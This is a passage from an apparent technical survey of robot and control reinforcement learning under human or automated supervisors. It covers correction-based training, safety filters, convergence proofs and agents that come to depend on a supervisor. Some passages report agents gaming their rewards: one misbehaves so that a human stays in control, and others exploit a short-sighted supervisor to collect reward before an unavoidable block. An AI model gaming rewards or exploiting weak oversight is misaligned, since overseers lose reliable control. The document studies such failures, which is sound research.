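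People can often judge actions better than they can perform them, and RLIF can take advantage of this. Suppose the best policy scores 100, a supervisor's judgement matches a policy that scores 95, and the same supervisor scores only 60 when acting. Luo and colleagues prove that the RLIF agent falls short of the best policy by at most the smaller of the two gaps from 100, here 5, plus a term for learning errors. Their corresponding limit for DAgger starts from 40, because a DAgger agent learns only from the supervisor's actions.

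The RLIF simulations are consistent with this. On a walking task, the simulated supervisor could reach only 20% of a good score itself but judged the agent's actions with a better value function. RLIF agents scored 103, compared with 12 to 20 for agents trained with versions of DAgger. When the same supervisor took over at random moments, RLIF scored only 19. Timing mattered much less with a highly skilled supervisor, whose random takeovers still led to a score of 107. With one real operator, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 100% success.

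Rewarding the correction instead would be a mistake. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which an agent learned nothing useful when every human-controlled step earned a reward of 1. The agent could collect the most reward by behaving badly enough to keep the person in control. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent human control would give a discounted return of 100.

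Peng and colleagues therefore set action values directly. They train the critic to give the person's action a value of 1 and the agent's overridden action a value of −1 in the same state. Ordinary updates, without any reward, then spread these values to earlier states. The method doesn't need to simulate what the overridden action would have done. In four test environments, including driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned much faster than TD3.

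A weaker reading of a takeover treats it only as a comparison between two movements. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes that the person prefers the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned, but not that the correction is the best possible.

### Training real robots with a person at hand

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines human corrections with a task reward. Its system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot receives a reward only when a classifier detects that the task is finished. The system keeps two replay pools and draws half of each training batch from each. Corrections go into both pools and the robot's own actions into only one, so the algorithm samples corrections more often. The overridden action gets no penalty,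 so the robot learns that it was bad only if it leads to less success.

HIL-SERL's robots reached 100% success within 1 to 2.5 hours on nearly all of their tasks, which included assembling furniture and inserting computer memory. HG-DAgger agents given a similar number of corrections averaged 54% across the ten individual tasks in which a person could take over. The corrections mattered most on the hardest tasks. Without them, but with 200 demonstrations, HIL-SERL's success rate was 48% on inserting memory and 0% on assembling a car dashboard. The share of steps under human control fell to zero as training went on.

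Other laboratories have found HIL-SERL much weaker when training time is short. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with HG-DAgger, SiLRI and the paper's own method. SiLRI, from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), adjusts how closely the robot must imitate the person in each state. The table gives each trained robot's success rate over 60 test runs without help.

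| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

When a person takes over, ReF-HIL ranks up to ten of the robot's preceding actions below a reference action learned from successful human runs. The person's corrections also define a region of plausible actions, within which the robot can improve on the person without being penalised for deviating. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes. On the cable task, success fell from 95% to 47% when the researchers removed the part that learns values from human successes.

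These results reverse the ranking of HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL. The most likely reason is training time, since imitation produces a usable policy early, while learning from rare successes takes longer but can eventually perform better. The tasks and robots also differed, and the spread of results comes from repeated tests of each final policy, not repeated training.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small bonus to each corrective action and uses two critics to avoid also rewarding the mistake that led to the correction. With a single critic, a bonus of 0.5 for the correction would add almost 0.5 to the value of the mistake, which could encourage the misbehaviour that Peng and colleagues observed. In *Q-OIL*, one critic learns from the task reward alone and supplies all estimates of future value, so the bonus never flows back to the mistake. The other critic adds the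 bonus to the corrective action and guides the actor.

Q-OIL outperformed five other methods in tests with four real users on two simulated tasks. Neither HIL-SERL nor RLIF learned within the available time. Q-OIL also succeeded in 50% of trials on a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket. A method that combined imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning, but gave no bonus, never succeeded.

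### Late, inconsistent and tired supervisors

Teegavarapu and colleagues also studied when people intervene. Eight participants supervised simulated robots on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. People stepped in after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while. The quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not a person was about to take over.

This is a problem for RLIF, which penalises only the last action. If a robot grips an object badly and a person takes over two seconds later, the −1 is assigned to a harmless movement. Later updates can pass some of the penalty back to the grip, but this takes more experience. ReF-HIL spreads the penalty over ten actions, but at ten actions a second this covers only one second, so it would still miss the grip. A longer window would include the grip but would also penalise more good actions.

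Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend each takeover forward in time. They predict where the agent would have gone if it had repeated its action, and assume that the person would have made the same correction at each of the next L steps. This teaches the agent about dangerous states that it never reached. A larger L covers more of these states but makes the assumed correction less likely to be right. When the robot requests help, the timing of the request affects how useful the resulting corrections are, so *TimelyDAgger* (2026) uses the expert's feedback to adjust that timing.

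None of these adjustments helps in tasks where the person cannot react before the harm occurs. Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable for such tasks, and Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down so that the person could react in time.

A late takeover can even give a mistake a high value. If the person finishes the task 20 steps after taking over, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's last mistake gets a value of about 0.82. HIL-SERL warns against long takeovers that end in success for this reason, especially early in training. It recommends short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore between them.

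People also correct the same situation in different ways. In the Q-OIL study, the corrections were worse than human demonstrations, and the trained robot's own actions had values at least as high as those of the corrections. Some differences were stylistic, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. An agent that copies both may fail to learn either grip. On one real task in the SiLRI experiments, HG-DAgger did well at first but dropped to 40% success as more poor corrections came in, while SiLRI still succeeded 100% of the time after 60 minutes. *GAINS* (2026) handles the inconsistency by estimating the whole range of returns an action might bring, then choosing the action whose bad outcomes are least bad.

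Tiredness has received less attention. Neither Saunders and colleagues nor Teegavarapu and colleagues report whether supervisors made more mistakes as a session went on. It could matter because staying alert for the agent's next mistake gets harder as the agent improves. In Pong, the supervisor initially had something to block about every two minutes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, its next attempt to enter would have come after some 22 hours of watching at the same speed.

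## Does learning converge while the supervisor stays in place?

A shield or a verified controller applies the same rule every time, unlike a person, whose attention may fade over a session. If the rule is fixed, the learning algorithm can treat the supervisor as part of the environment, and existing convergence proofs apply.

### The supervisor as part of the environment

Most convergence proofs in reinforcement learning concern Markov decision processes. In such a process, the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and this dependence never changes. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the supervisor executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The filtered environment then has these probabilities and rewards:

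P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

If φ and the original environment's P and r stay the same over time, the filtered environment is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the command "hold speed" makes the rover brake when it is near a wall.

Alshiekh and colleagues make this argument for shields and attach two conditions. If the supervisor picks a replacement at random, the probability of each replacement must stay constant over time. The agent must also be able to observe any memory the supervisor uses. In their water tank example, the supervisor's response to "close" depends on when the valve last moved. If the agent sees only the water level, the same command at the same level can have different results.

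Other supervisors have a less obvious memory. The rover's backup controller keeps control until there is enough open space, so the state must include which controller is in charge. A predictive supervisor may fall back on the previous step's plan when its search fails, so the state must include that plan too.

The learning algorithm's requirements for convergence still apply. Q-learning with a table of values converges if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. In the filtered environment, "every action" includes proposals that the supervisor always blocks. If seven of ten proposals lead to the same braking, Q-learning has to learn the value of braking seven times. However, the agent doesn't have to explore states that the supervisor prevents it from reaching.

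The convergence argument still applies with a block penalty if the penalty is bounded and its formula is fixed. It doesn't apply if a Lagrange multiplier changes the reward during training, or if the supervisor is still learning.

### What a perfect supervisor guarantees

Learning can converge and still give a poor result, because the supervisor might block the best safe behaviour. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn that behaviour if the supervisor is as permissive as safety allows.

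The proof uses the largest set of states from which some policy is certain to avoid harm forever. This set contains every recoverable state and possibly more, because another policy may save the system where the backup controller cannot. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the set. A perfect supervisor always executes a safe action and never changes a safe proposal.

With such a supervisor, the theorem establishes three things:

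- **Safety:** The system never leaves the largest safe set during training, whatever the agent proposes.
- **Convergence:** An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- **Performance:** If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, the policy and the supervisor together are within ε of the best policy that never causes harm.

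Safety follows directly from the definitions. The performance result comes from comparing the two environments in both directions.

The filter leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged, so a safe policy earns the same return in the filtered environment as it does without the filter. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return.

For any policy in the filtered environment, the actions that the supervisor executes form a policy for the original environment. This policy takes only safe actions and earns the same return, so the best filtered return cannot be higher than the best safe return. The two are equal, and a policy that falls short of the best return by ε in one environment falls short by ε in the other.

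This argument assumes that a safe policy never leaves the largest safe set. Oh and colleagues prove this by supposing that some policy could stay safe from a state outside the set. Adding that state, and all the states the policy might visit from there, to the set would produce a larger safe set, which contradicts the definition.

They prove that the best returns are equal with the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state through the values of the states that follow:

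V(s) = max [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)]

E is the average over possible next states. The maximum is over all proposals in the filtered environment and over only the safe actions in the original one. The supervisor's outputs are exactly the safe actions, so both maxima cover the same outcomes. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values in the two environments must be equal. In the earlier example with "go", "brake" and "brake gently", three proposals lead to two outcomes, and the best value is 20 in both environments.

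### Supervisors that are not perfect

Few real supervisors meet the definition, since most also block some safe actions. The two-way comparison still works for such a supervisor if "permitted" replaces "safe" throughout, but the agent learns the best permitted behaviour, which may be worse than the best safe behaviour. For example, the rover's margins keep it at least 0.21 m from every obstacle, even at walking pace or slower. If the shortest route leaves only 0.15 m on each side, the best permitted policy takes a detour regardless of how long the agent trains.

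| Supervisor | Training stays safe | Convergence proofs apply | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | The best safe behaviour |
| Blocks every unsafe action and some safe ones | Yes | Yes | The best permitted behaviour |
| Fixed neural network | Not guaranteed | Yes | The best behaviour under this supervisor, which may be unsafe |
| Neural network that is still learning | Not guaranteed | No | No guarantee |

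The theorem also requires that a largest safe set exist and that every episode start inside it. If a drone faces gusts of unlimited strength, there may be no state from which it is certain to avoid a crash. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible when disturbances are unbounded. The environment must also stay the same, so the assumption fails if a motor wears or other drivers adapt to the agent.

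The main requirement that neural supervisors fail to meet is that the supervisor be perfect. Oh and colleagues test on tasks with 40 and 72 observations, far too many to compute the largest safe set exactly. They therefore train a network to score how safe a state is, along with a fallback policy, and build two supervisors from these.

One supervisor relies on the network's score, so an error in the score can let an unsafe action through. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car safely comes almost to a standstill. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so this check is valid even if the network is inaccurate. However, it blocks a safe action whenever the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time. Only the second supervisor prevented every violation during training.

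*FAITH* applies the same theorem to a supervisor that trains alongside the agent, but states that the result is not a guarantee for the deployed controller. The network that estimates safety discounts future harm, so its target can differ from the true safety value even without approximation error. The supervisor is also fixed only during each policy update.

A strong push can take a humanoid robot out of the largest safe set. Projection is then undefined, because there is no safe action to project onto. FAITH's supervisor instead minimises the squared correction plus λ times the predicted harm. If the minimisation is exact, the predicted harm of the chosen action exceeds the lowest possible value by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. If D is 2 and λ is 100, the excess is at most 0.04.

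### What a block penalty changes

Suppose each block also subtracts a penalty p from the agent's reward. If we change the best policy in the filtered environment so that it proposes what the supervisor would have executed, the system behaves as before and earns the same reward, but the supervisor no longer blocks anything. The best achievable return is therefore the same with and without the penalty. The penalty only breaks ties between otherwise equally good policies, favouring those that the supervisor never blocks. This holds for any positive p, and also for penalties based on the size of the correction.

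A learned policy is rarely exactly optimal, and then the size of the penalty matters. Let N be the expected number of blocks, with later blocks discounted like rewards. If the policy's penalised return is within ε of the best, its task return is also within ε of the best, and

N ≤ ε/p

With a discount factor of 0.99, a block on every step gives N = 100. If ε is 1 and p is 0.1, N can be as high as 10, equivalent to a block on one step in ten. Raising p to 10 lowers that limit to one step in a thousand. This assumes ε stays the same, but a very large penalty can make learning less accurate.

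The argument fails if the agent cannot propose the replacement action itself, as with the short list of actions described earlier. It also fails if the agent's policy class is too narrow, meaning that the agent cannot represent the behaviour it would need. Suppose two equally common situations look identical to the agent, because only the supervisor has the sensor that distinguishes them. In one, the road is clear, and "go" earns 2 while "brake" earns 1. In the other, the supervisor replaces "go" with "brake", which earns 1. The agent has to make the same proposal in both:

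- **Always "go":** (2 + 1 − p)/2 per step on average
- **Always "brake":** (1 + 1)/2 = 1 per step on average

If the penalty p is below 1, the agent proposes "go" and relies on the supervisor, which is the best it can do. If p is above 1, the penalty makes the agent brake even on a clear road, and its average reward falls from 1.5 to 1.

Markgraf and colleagues used A2C, an on-policy algorithm, to test penalties on four simulated tasks. The penalty was the squared correction multiplied by a weight. The table shows the average return after training, with the average number of interventions in brackets.

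| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a building's energy | −14.1 (17.5) | −14.1 (12.6) | −13.9 (7.3) | −13.4 (2.2) |
| Balancing a quadrotor | −66 (200) | −50 (162) | −53 (98) | −52 (80) |
| Balancing a pendulum | −177 (170) | −33 (1) | −25 (0.5) | −156 (39) |
| Navigating around obstacles | −19 (57) | −22 (66) | −41 (97) | −56 (100) |

Only the energy task matches the exact theory: the penalty led to far fewer interventions and almost the same return. The quadrotor and pendulum agents also earned higher returns with a small penalty. A penalty cannot raise the best achievable return, so the agents trained without one must have stopped well short of that maximum.

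In the navigation task, heavier penalties led to lower returns and more interventions. Those agents were also far from optimal, because they could have earned the same return with no interventions by proposing the executed actions directly. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the conflict between safety and speed in this task, where an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal. The results vary a lot between runs, but the fall in return from −19 to −56 is too large to be due to chance alone.

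### Why deep networks can get stuck

The theorem guarantees convergence under the supervisor only for algorithms that converge in ordinary environments. Oh and colleagues give as examples Q-learning with a table, a class of actor-critic methods, and an idealised form of SAC. In a deep network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and there is no general proof that training reaches a near-optimal policy even without a supervisor. The four runs that stalled in Kushwaha and Biron's cart-and-pole experiment therefore do not contradict the theorem. Those agents never became near-optimal in the filtered environment, so the theorem's performance result did not apply to them.

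A supervisor can make learning harder through action aliasing. The effect depends on how the algorithm calculates the gradient it uses to update the policy.

For A2C and similar on-policy algorithms, the underlying formula is

∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(a | s) × G]

J is the expected return, π(a | s) is the probability of proposing a, and G is the return that followed. The supervisor affects only G. As *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) points out, the gradient estimate therefore stays correct on average if the supervisor projects actions deterministically. Under further smoothness assumptions, no small change within the permitted actions can improve a policy at which this gradient is zero.

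Markgraf and colleagues also prove that for algorithms like A2C, which estimate the value of states but not of individual actions, putting the supervisor in the environment produces the same updates at every step as putting it in the policy.

An estimate that is correct on average can still contain almost no information. For the rover at 0.45 m, every proposed deceleration below 0.76 m/s² has the same result. If the agent's proposals follow a bell curve centred on 0.3 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one in 500,000 exceeds 0.76. The agent almost never sees a different outcome, so it has almost nothing to learn from. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about one proposal in 16 does. Random exploration can therefore move an agent out of a flat region like this one, but only if its proposals vary widely enough.

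TD3 and DDPG instead follow the slope of the critic's estimates. If the supervisor is part of the policy, the calculation multiplies three factors:

change in proposal × effect of the proposal on the executed action × effect of the executed action on value

Aliasing removes part of the middle factor. Suppose a robot sets its acceleration in two directions, and a wall limits the first to 0.5. Projection turns a proposal of (0.9, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.2). Small changes to the first number don't affect the executed action, but changes to the second still do. If another wall limits the second direction to 0.1, the executed action becomes (0.5, 0.1), and small changes to either number have no effect. In an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, a navigation policy gets stuck in a corner like this.

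Adding a penalty to the reward cannot restore the missing factor, so Markgraf and colleagues compare two additions to the actor's training. The first is a term for the current distance between the proposed and executed actions. This distance is zero once the proposal reaches the edge of the permitted set, so the term cannot push the proposal further inside. The second is another critic, which learns from raw proposals to predict all future corrections and can move the proposal into the interior.

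With TD3 and the best weight for each method, the distance term raised the quadrotor's return from −66 to −49, and the second critic raised it to −44. In the navigation task, where the best action usually lies on the edge, the distance term did better, raising the return from −51 to −26, while the second critic raised it to −31.

With a backup controller that ignores the proposal, the middle factor is zero in every direction. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that the sudden switch between controllers also makes the critic's estimates less reliable near the boundary. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead:

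executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × backup action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. At λ = 0.7, 30% of any change in the proposal still reaches the environment, so the actor has a gradient to follow. At that weight, the blend also reduces the standard deviation of the exploration noise by 70%. Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe learned stably in simulated control tasks and matched or outperformed other safe learning methods.

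Blending does not meet one of the conditions for a perfect supervisor, because it also changes proposals that are already safe. The agent can compensate by proposing something more extreme, but only within the limits of its controls. Suppose λ is 0.5 for the rover at 0.45 m, and the agent can propose decelerations from 0 to 1.6 m/s². The backup controller brakes at 1.6, so the rover decelerates at 0.8 even if the agent proposes 0, although 0.76 would have been safe.

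## Does the agent stay safe when the supervisor is removed?

The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies only to the agent and its supervisor together, but engineers sometimes have to run the agent alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) mentions supervisors that need heavy computation, which may be available only during training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters a walking robot's actions only in simulation, because such robots have noisy sensors and little computing power to spare.

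### How many unsafe proposals remain

If each block carries a penalty of p and the agent's penalised return is within ε of the best possible, its expected discounted number of blocks, N, is at most ε/p. This is because some policy earns the best return without any blocks, so each block adds p to the agent's shortfall.

This limit applies while the supervisor is on. Comparing two copies of the agent, one with a supervisor and one without, shows what it implies for the agent alone. If both copies start in the same state and meet the same random events, they behave identically until the supervisor first blocks a proposal. If the supervisor never lets a harmful action through, the unsupervised copy cannot cause harm before that moment, so its probability of causing harm is at most the probability that the supervisor blocks the supervised copy at least once.

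With a discount factor of 0.99, ε = 1 and p = 20, N is at most 0.05. A first block at step t adds 0.99ᵗ to N, so the probability of a block within the first 100 steps is at most 0.05/0.99⁹⁹, or about 14%. For 300 steps the same calculation gives more than 100%, so the limit is uninformative for runs of that length or longer. It also doesn't bound the damage that follows the first unsafe action. From then on, the unsupervised agent may be in states where it has never practised, because the supervisor always kept it out of them.

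A larger penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because in practice ε usually grows with p. Suppose random exploration pushes one proposal in 1,000 over the safety limit. N is then 0.1 whatever the penalty, and the agent loses 0.1p. Raising p from 20 to 200 raises that loss from 2 to 20 without preventing any blocks. The larger penalty helps only if the agent responds by keeping further from the limit. The drone agents did respond, since raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 increased their return without the filter from 31 to 211.

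### SAILR's blocking rule

Wagener and colleagues build a complete training method, SAILR, around this argument. It needs a backup policy that is probably safe from the starting states and an estimate of how risky each action is, but the supervisor does not have to be perfect.

Let risk(s, a) be the estimated probability of harm if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on. Later harm counts for less, as with rewards. Let risk(s, backup) be the same estimate if the backup policy takes over immediately. The supervisor blocks the action if

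risk(s, a) − risk(s, backup) > η

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. Suppose η is 0.01. On dry ground, where the backup policy's own risk is 0.001, the supervisor blocks an action with a risk of 0.05. On ice, where the backup policy has a risk of 0.6, the supervisor allows an action with the same risk, because taking over would not help. A rule with a fixed ceiling of 0.05 would block everything on the ice.

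If the backup policy chooses from the same actions as the agent, comparing actions with the backup policy also guarantees that the agent always has a permitted choice, because the action with the lowest estimated risk cannot be riskier than the backup policy's choice. A backup that the agent cannot imitate, such as an external kill switch, is acceptable only if the agent has a permitted action of its own in every state where it might be blocked.

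### Training in a substitute process

The agent learns from a substitute process that matches the real environment until the first block, when the agent receives a reward of −1 and the episode ends. In the real environment, the backup policy takes over to keep the system safe, but the agent does not train on those steps.

SAILR repeats the following steps until it has used up its training budget:

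1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm supplies a policy for collecting data.
2. The policy runs in the real environment, and the backup policy acts after a block.
3. SAILR cuts each run at the first block and records the blocked proposal with a reward of −1.
4. The learning algorithm updates the agent from these shortened runs.
5. If the designer wishes, SAILR uses the full runs to improve the risk estimates.

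Wagener and colleagues assume that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that avoids blocks therefore always collects at least 0, which is better than the −1 it receives for a block, so it cannot gain by triggering a block to end a bad episode early. They prove that any negative reward for a block makes every optimal policy in the substitute process avoid blocks completely.

### What the theorem guarantees

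The theorem compares the trained agent, running without a supervisor, with any other policy, such as the best safe one. Let P be the probability that the comparison policy would ever trigger a block, with later blocks discounted. If the agent's return in the substitute process is within ε of the best possible there, its return in the real environment falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

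2P/(1 − γ) + ε

and its discounted probability of causing harm is at most

risk(start, backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε

The number σ measures errors in the risk estimates. It is the largest amount by which an action's estimated risk is below the discounted risk that the same estimator gives one step later.

The performance half follows from how much a block can lower the comparison policy's return in the substitute process. Each block brings a penalty of 1 and the loss of at most 1/(1 − γ) in later rewards, so the policy's return there drops by at most P × (1 + 1/(1 − γ)). The trained agent comes within ε of that return. It does at least as well in the real environment, where it receives no penalties and its episodes continue past the points where a block would have ended them.

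With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger a block with probability 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of 2 plus ε. The proof gives 1.01, which Wagener and colleagues round up to get a simpler formula. The loss disappears if the best policy is perfectly safe and the supervisor uses the safest possible backup policy, exact risk estimates and a threshold of 0. If the supervisor is so cautious that it would block the best policy half the time, the theorem allows a loss of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

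The safety half is much more demanding. While the supervisor is on, each permitted action can add up to η + σ to the risk, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the total can reach 100(η + σ). Removing the supervisor then adds at most the probability of a block, which is ε/p, or ε when the penalty p is 1.

| Backup policy's risk | η + σ | ε | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.021 |
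| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.111 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Above 1, so no guarantee |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | Above 1, so no guarantee |

The threshold and the estimation error together must therefore be well below 0.01. The case in the last row may be harder to avoid. An agent within 1 point of the best return of 100 has learned its task very well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Raising the penalty to 10 would reduce the contribution of ε from 1 to 0.1 and raise the possible performance loss only from 1.01 to 1.1, as long as ε did not grow with the penalty.

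### SAILR in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, using PPO as the learning algorithm. The first is a point that earns rewards for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5 but must stay within 2.5 of the centre line. Its backup policy brakes to a stop. The second is the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that earns rewards for speed and must keep one part of its body at a height between 0.4 and 1.

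The experiments compared SAILR with a method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, a version of that method that filters actions with a learned critic, and constrained policy optimization. On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR had higher return and better safety without the supervisor than these methods, and fewer violations during training. On the half-cheetah, SAILR and constrained policy optimization had similar returns after training, but SAILR had "orders of magnitude" fewer violations during training.

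The theorem can't explain most of these results. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, with thresholds of 0.08 for the point robot's learned risk estimate and 0.2 for the half-cheetah's planner. These settings make the threshold term in the safety limit 8 for the point robot and 20 for the half-cheetah. Only the point robots whose supervisor simulated the backup policy had a threshold of 0, and even their risk estimates would need to be very accurate for the theorem to explain their results.

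The half-cheetah experiment also included a simpler supervisor, which predicted the robot's height one step ahead and blocked any action that would take the height outside a slightly narrower range. This supervisor allowed no violations during training, but the agents were consistently unsafe once it was removed. Agents trained with a supervisor that predicted 16 steps ahead stayed safe without it.

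Wagener and colleagues think the one-step supervisor failed because it could let the robot enter a state where it would block every action. The agent may then earn more by collecting rewards on the way to that state and taking the penalty at the end. In their example, one route is safe but earns nothing, while another earns 1 and leads to a dead end where the supervisor blocks the only available action. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent takes the second route unless the penalty exceeds 1.01. To deter the agent, the penalty must exceed 2.7 if the dead end comes 100 steps after the reward, and 152 if it comes 500 steps after. An agent that has learned this route causes harm every time it runs without the supervisor.

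Varying the half-cheetah's penalty supported this explanation. With the 16-step supervisor, the agent learned to be safe under any penalty above zero, but with the one-step supervisor it did so only when the penalty was relatively large. With both supervisors, larger penalties made agents safer after the supervisor was removed but reduced their return. Agents also learned to be safe sooner with larger penalties, unlike in the lava experiment, where no supervisor ended the episode before the harm.

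### Agents that depend on the supervisor

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested removing the supervisor in two-player Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, the supervisor calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision over the next several steps for each corridor. It blocks the corridors where that probability is too high.

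Some agents received no information about blocks. Others received a reward of −100 for every blocked corridor at a crossing, including corridors they had not proposed. The strict supervisor blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1%, and the permissive one allowed risks up to 50%. All agents trained for 270,000 steps with deep Q-learning.

During training, every group with a supervisor earned more reward than the group without one. Agents that received the −100 signal from the permissive supervisor did slightly better than agents that received no signal. The ranking changed when Könighofer and colleagues switched the supervisor off. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for agents whose rewards encouraged them to attack the other snake. In the games with a supervisor, every group used the strict one.

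| Training | Wins without supervisor | Wins with supervisor | Wins lost by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict supervisor, no signal | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict supervisor, −100 per blocked corridor | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive supervisor, −100 per blocked corridor | 741 | 925 | 184 |

The agents perform almost equally well with the supervisor on, so their task skills are similar and the last column is a fair measure of how much they depend on it. The −100 signal closed less than half of the gap in wins between agents trained with a supervisor but no signal and agents trained without a supervisor. More cautious agents, which concentrated on eating apples, showed the same pattern. Without any signal, they did not learn to avoid collisions. The strict supervisor's signal reduced collisions considerably, but not to the level of agents trained without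 a supervisor.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because the agent receives it for actions that might lead to a collision later, instead of for the final action that causes one. This conflicts with Massiani and colleagues' advice to penalise the earlier of two linked failures. Another likely cause is that the supervised agents never saw what happens after a mistake. An agent trained without a supervisor collides many times, but it also encounters many dangerous situations and learns to escape from some of them. The fixed size of the penalty may also mislead the agent, since it receives the same −100 for a corridor with a 2% risk as for one that leads to certain death.

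By contrast, Phan and colleagues' penalised pendulum agents made no unrecoverable proposals in 1,000 runs without a supervisor. The pendulum task has no opponent and a state of four numbers, and the agents trained for a million steps. They were probably much closer to optimal, in the sense used in the ε/p limit, than the Snake players. A penalty may therefore be enough to keep an agent safe on a small task it can master, but not on one where it still makes many mistakes.

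In the largest study of whether agents come to depend on a supervisor, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with PPO or SAC. They varied the type of supervisor, the penalty and whether the agent was told which action had replaced its own, with 10 random seeds for each combination. They tested every agent with and without a supervisor. They conclude that training with a supervisor "always runs the risk of forming dependence", and that a well-designed reward function is essential. Supervisors that switched to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set interfered least with learning.

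Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier comparisons between safe and ordinary reinforcement learning. In some of them, the safe agents had easier starting positions or more careful tuning, or the ordinary agents had to learn to continue after a crash. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Training with a filter and deploying without one

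*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes training with a filter alone from "filter-aware" training, which also penalises corrections or adds another safety term. Yang and colleagues tested both on a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles.

The filter uses a barrier function equal to the robot's clearance from the nearest obstacle or wall, and limits how fast that clearance may shrink. If the limit is 1 m/s per metre of clearance, a robot 0.5 m from an obstacle may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the agent proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s.

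Yang and colleagues add the amount by which the proposal breaks the limit to the bounded correction penalty described earlier, then multiply the sum by 100. With σ set to 0.5, as in their experiment, each term is about 0.3 in this example, so the total penalty is about 60. Progress towards the goal earns at most 20 per step, so the penalty for a proposal like this one always exceeds the reward for progress on that step.

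Yang and colleagues trained agents with the filter, the penalty, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

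The agent trained with only the filter did worse on its own than the agent trained with no safety measures. This matches the Snake results, in which agents that received no signal about blocks depended most on the supervisor.

The agent trained with both the filter and the penalty did far better, but the penalty accounts for almost all of its advantage. It succeeded in only eight more runs out of 1,000 than the agent trained with the penalty alone, which could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger when random disturbances affected the robot's movements, with success rates of 91.7% and 87.6%. The filter's clearest benefits came during training, when it prevented violations and helped the agent learn faster.

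The agent trained with both measures still failed more often when the filter was removed, in 73 of 1,000 runs compared with 10 with the filter. Yang and colleagues prove a safety result for the filtered system but not for the policy on its own, so the 73 failures do not contradict it. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on what a collision would damage.

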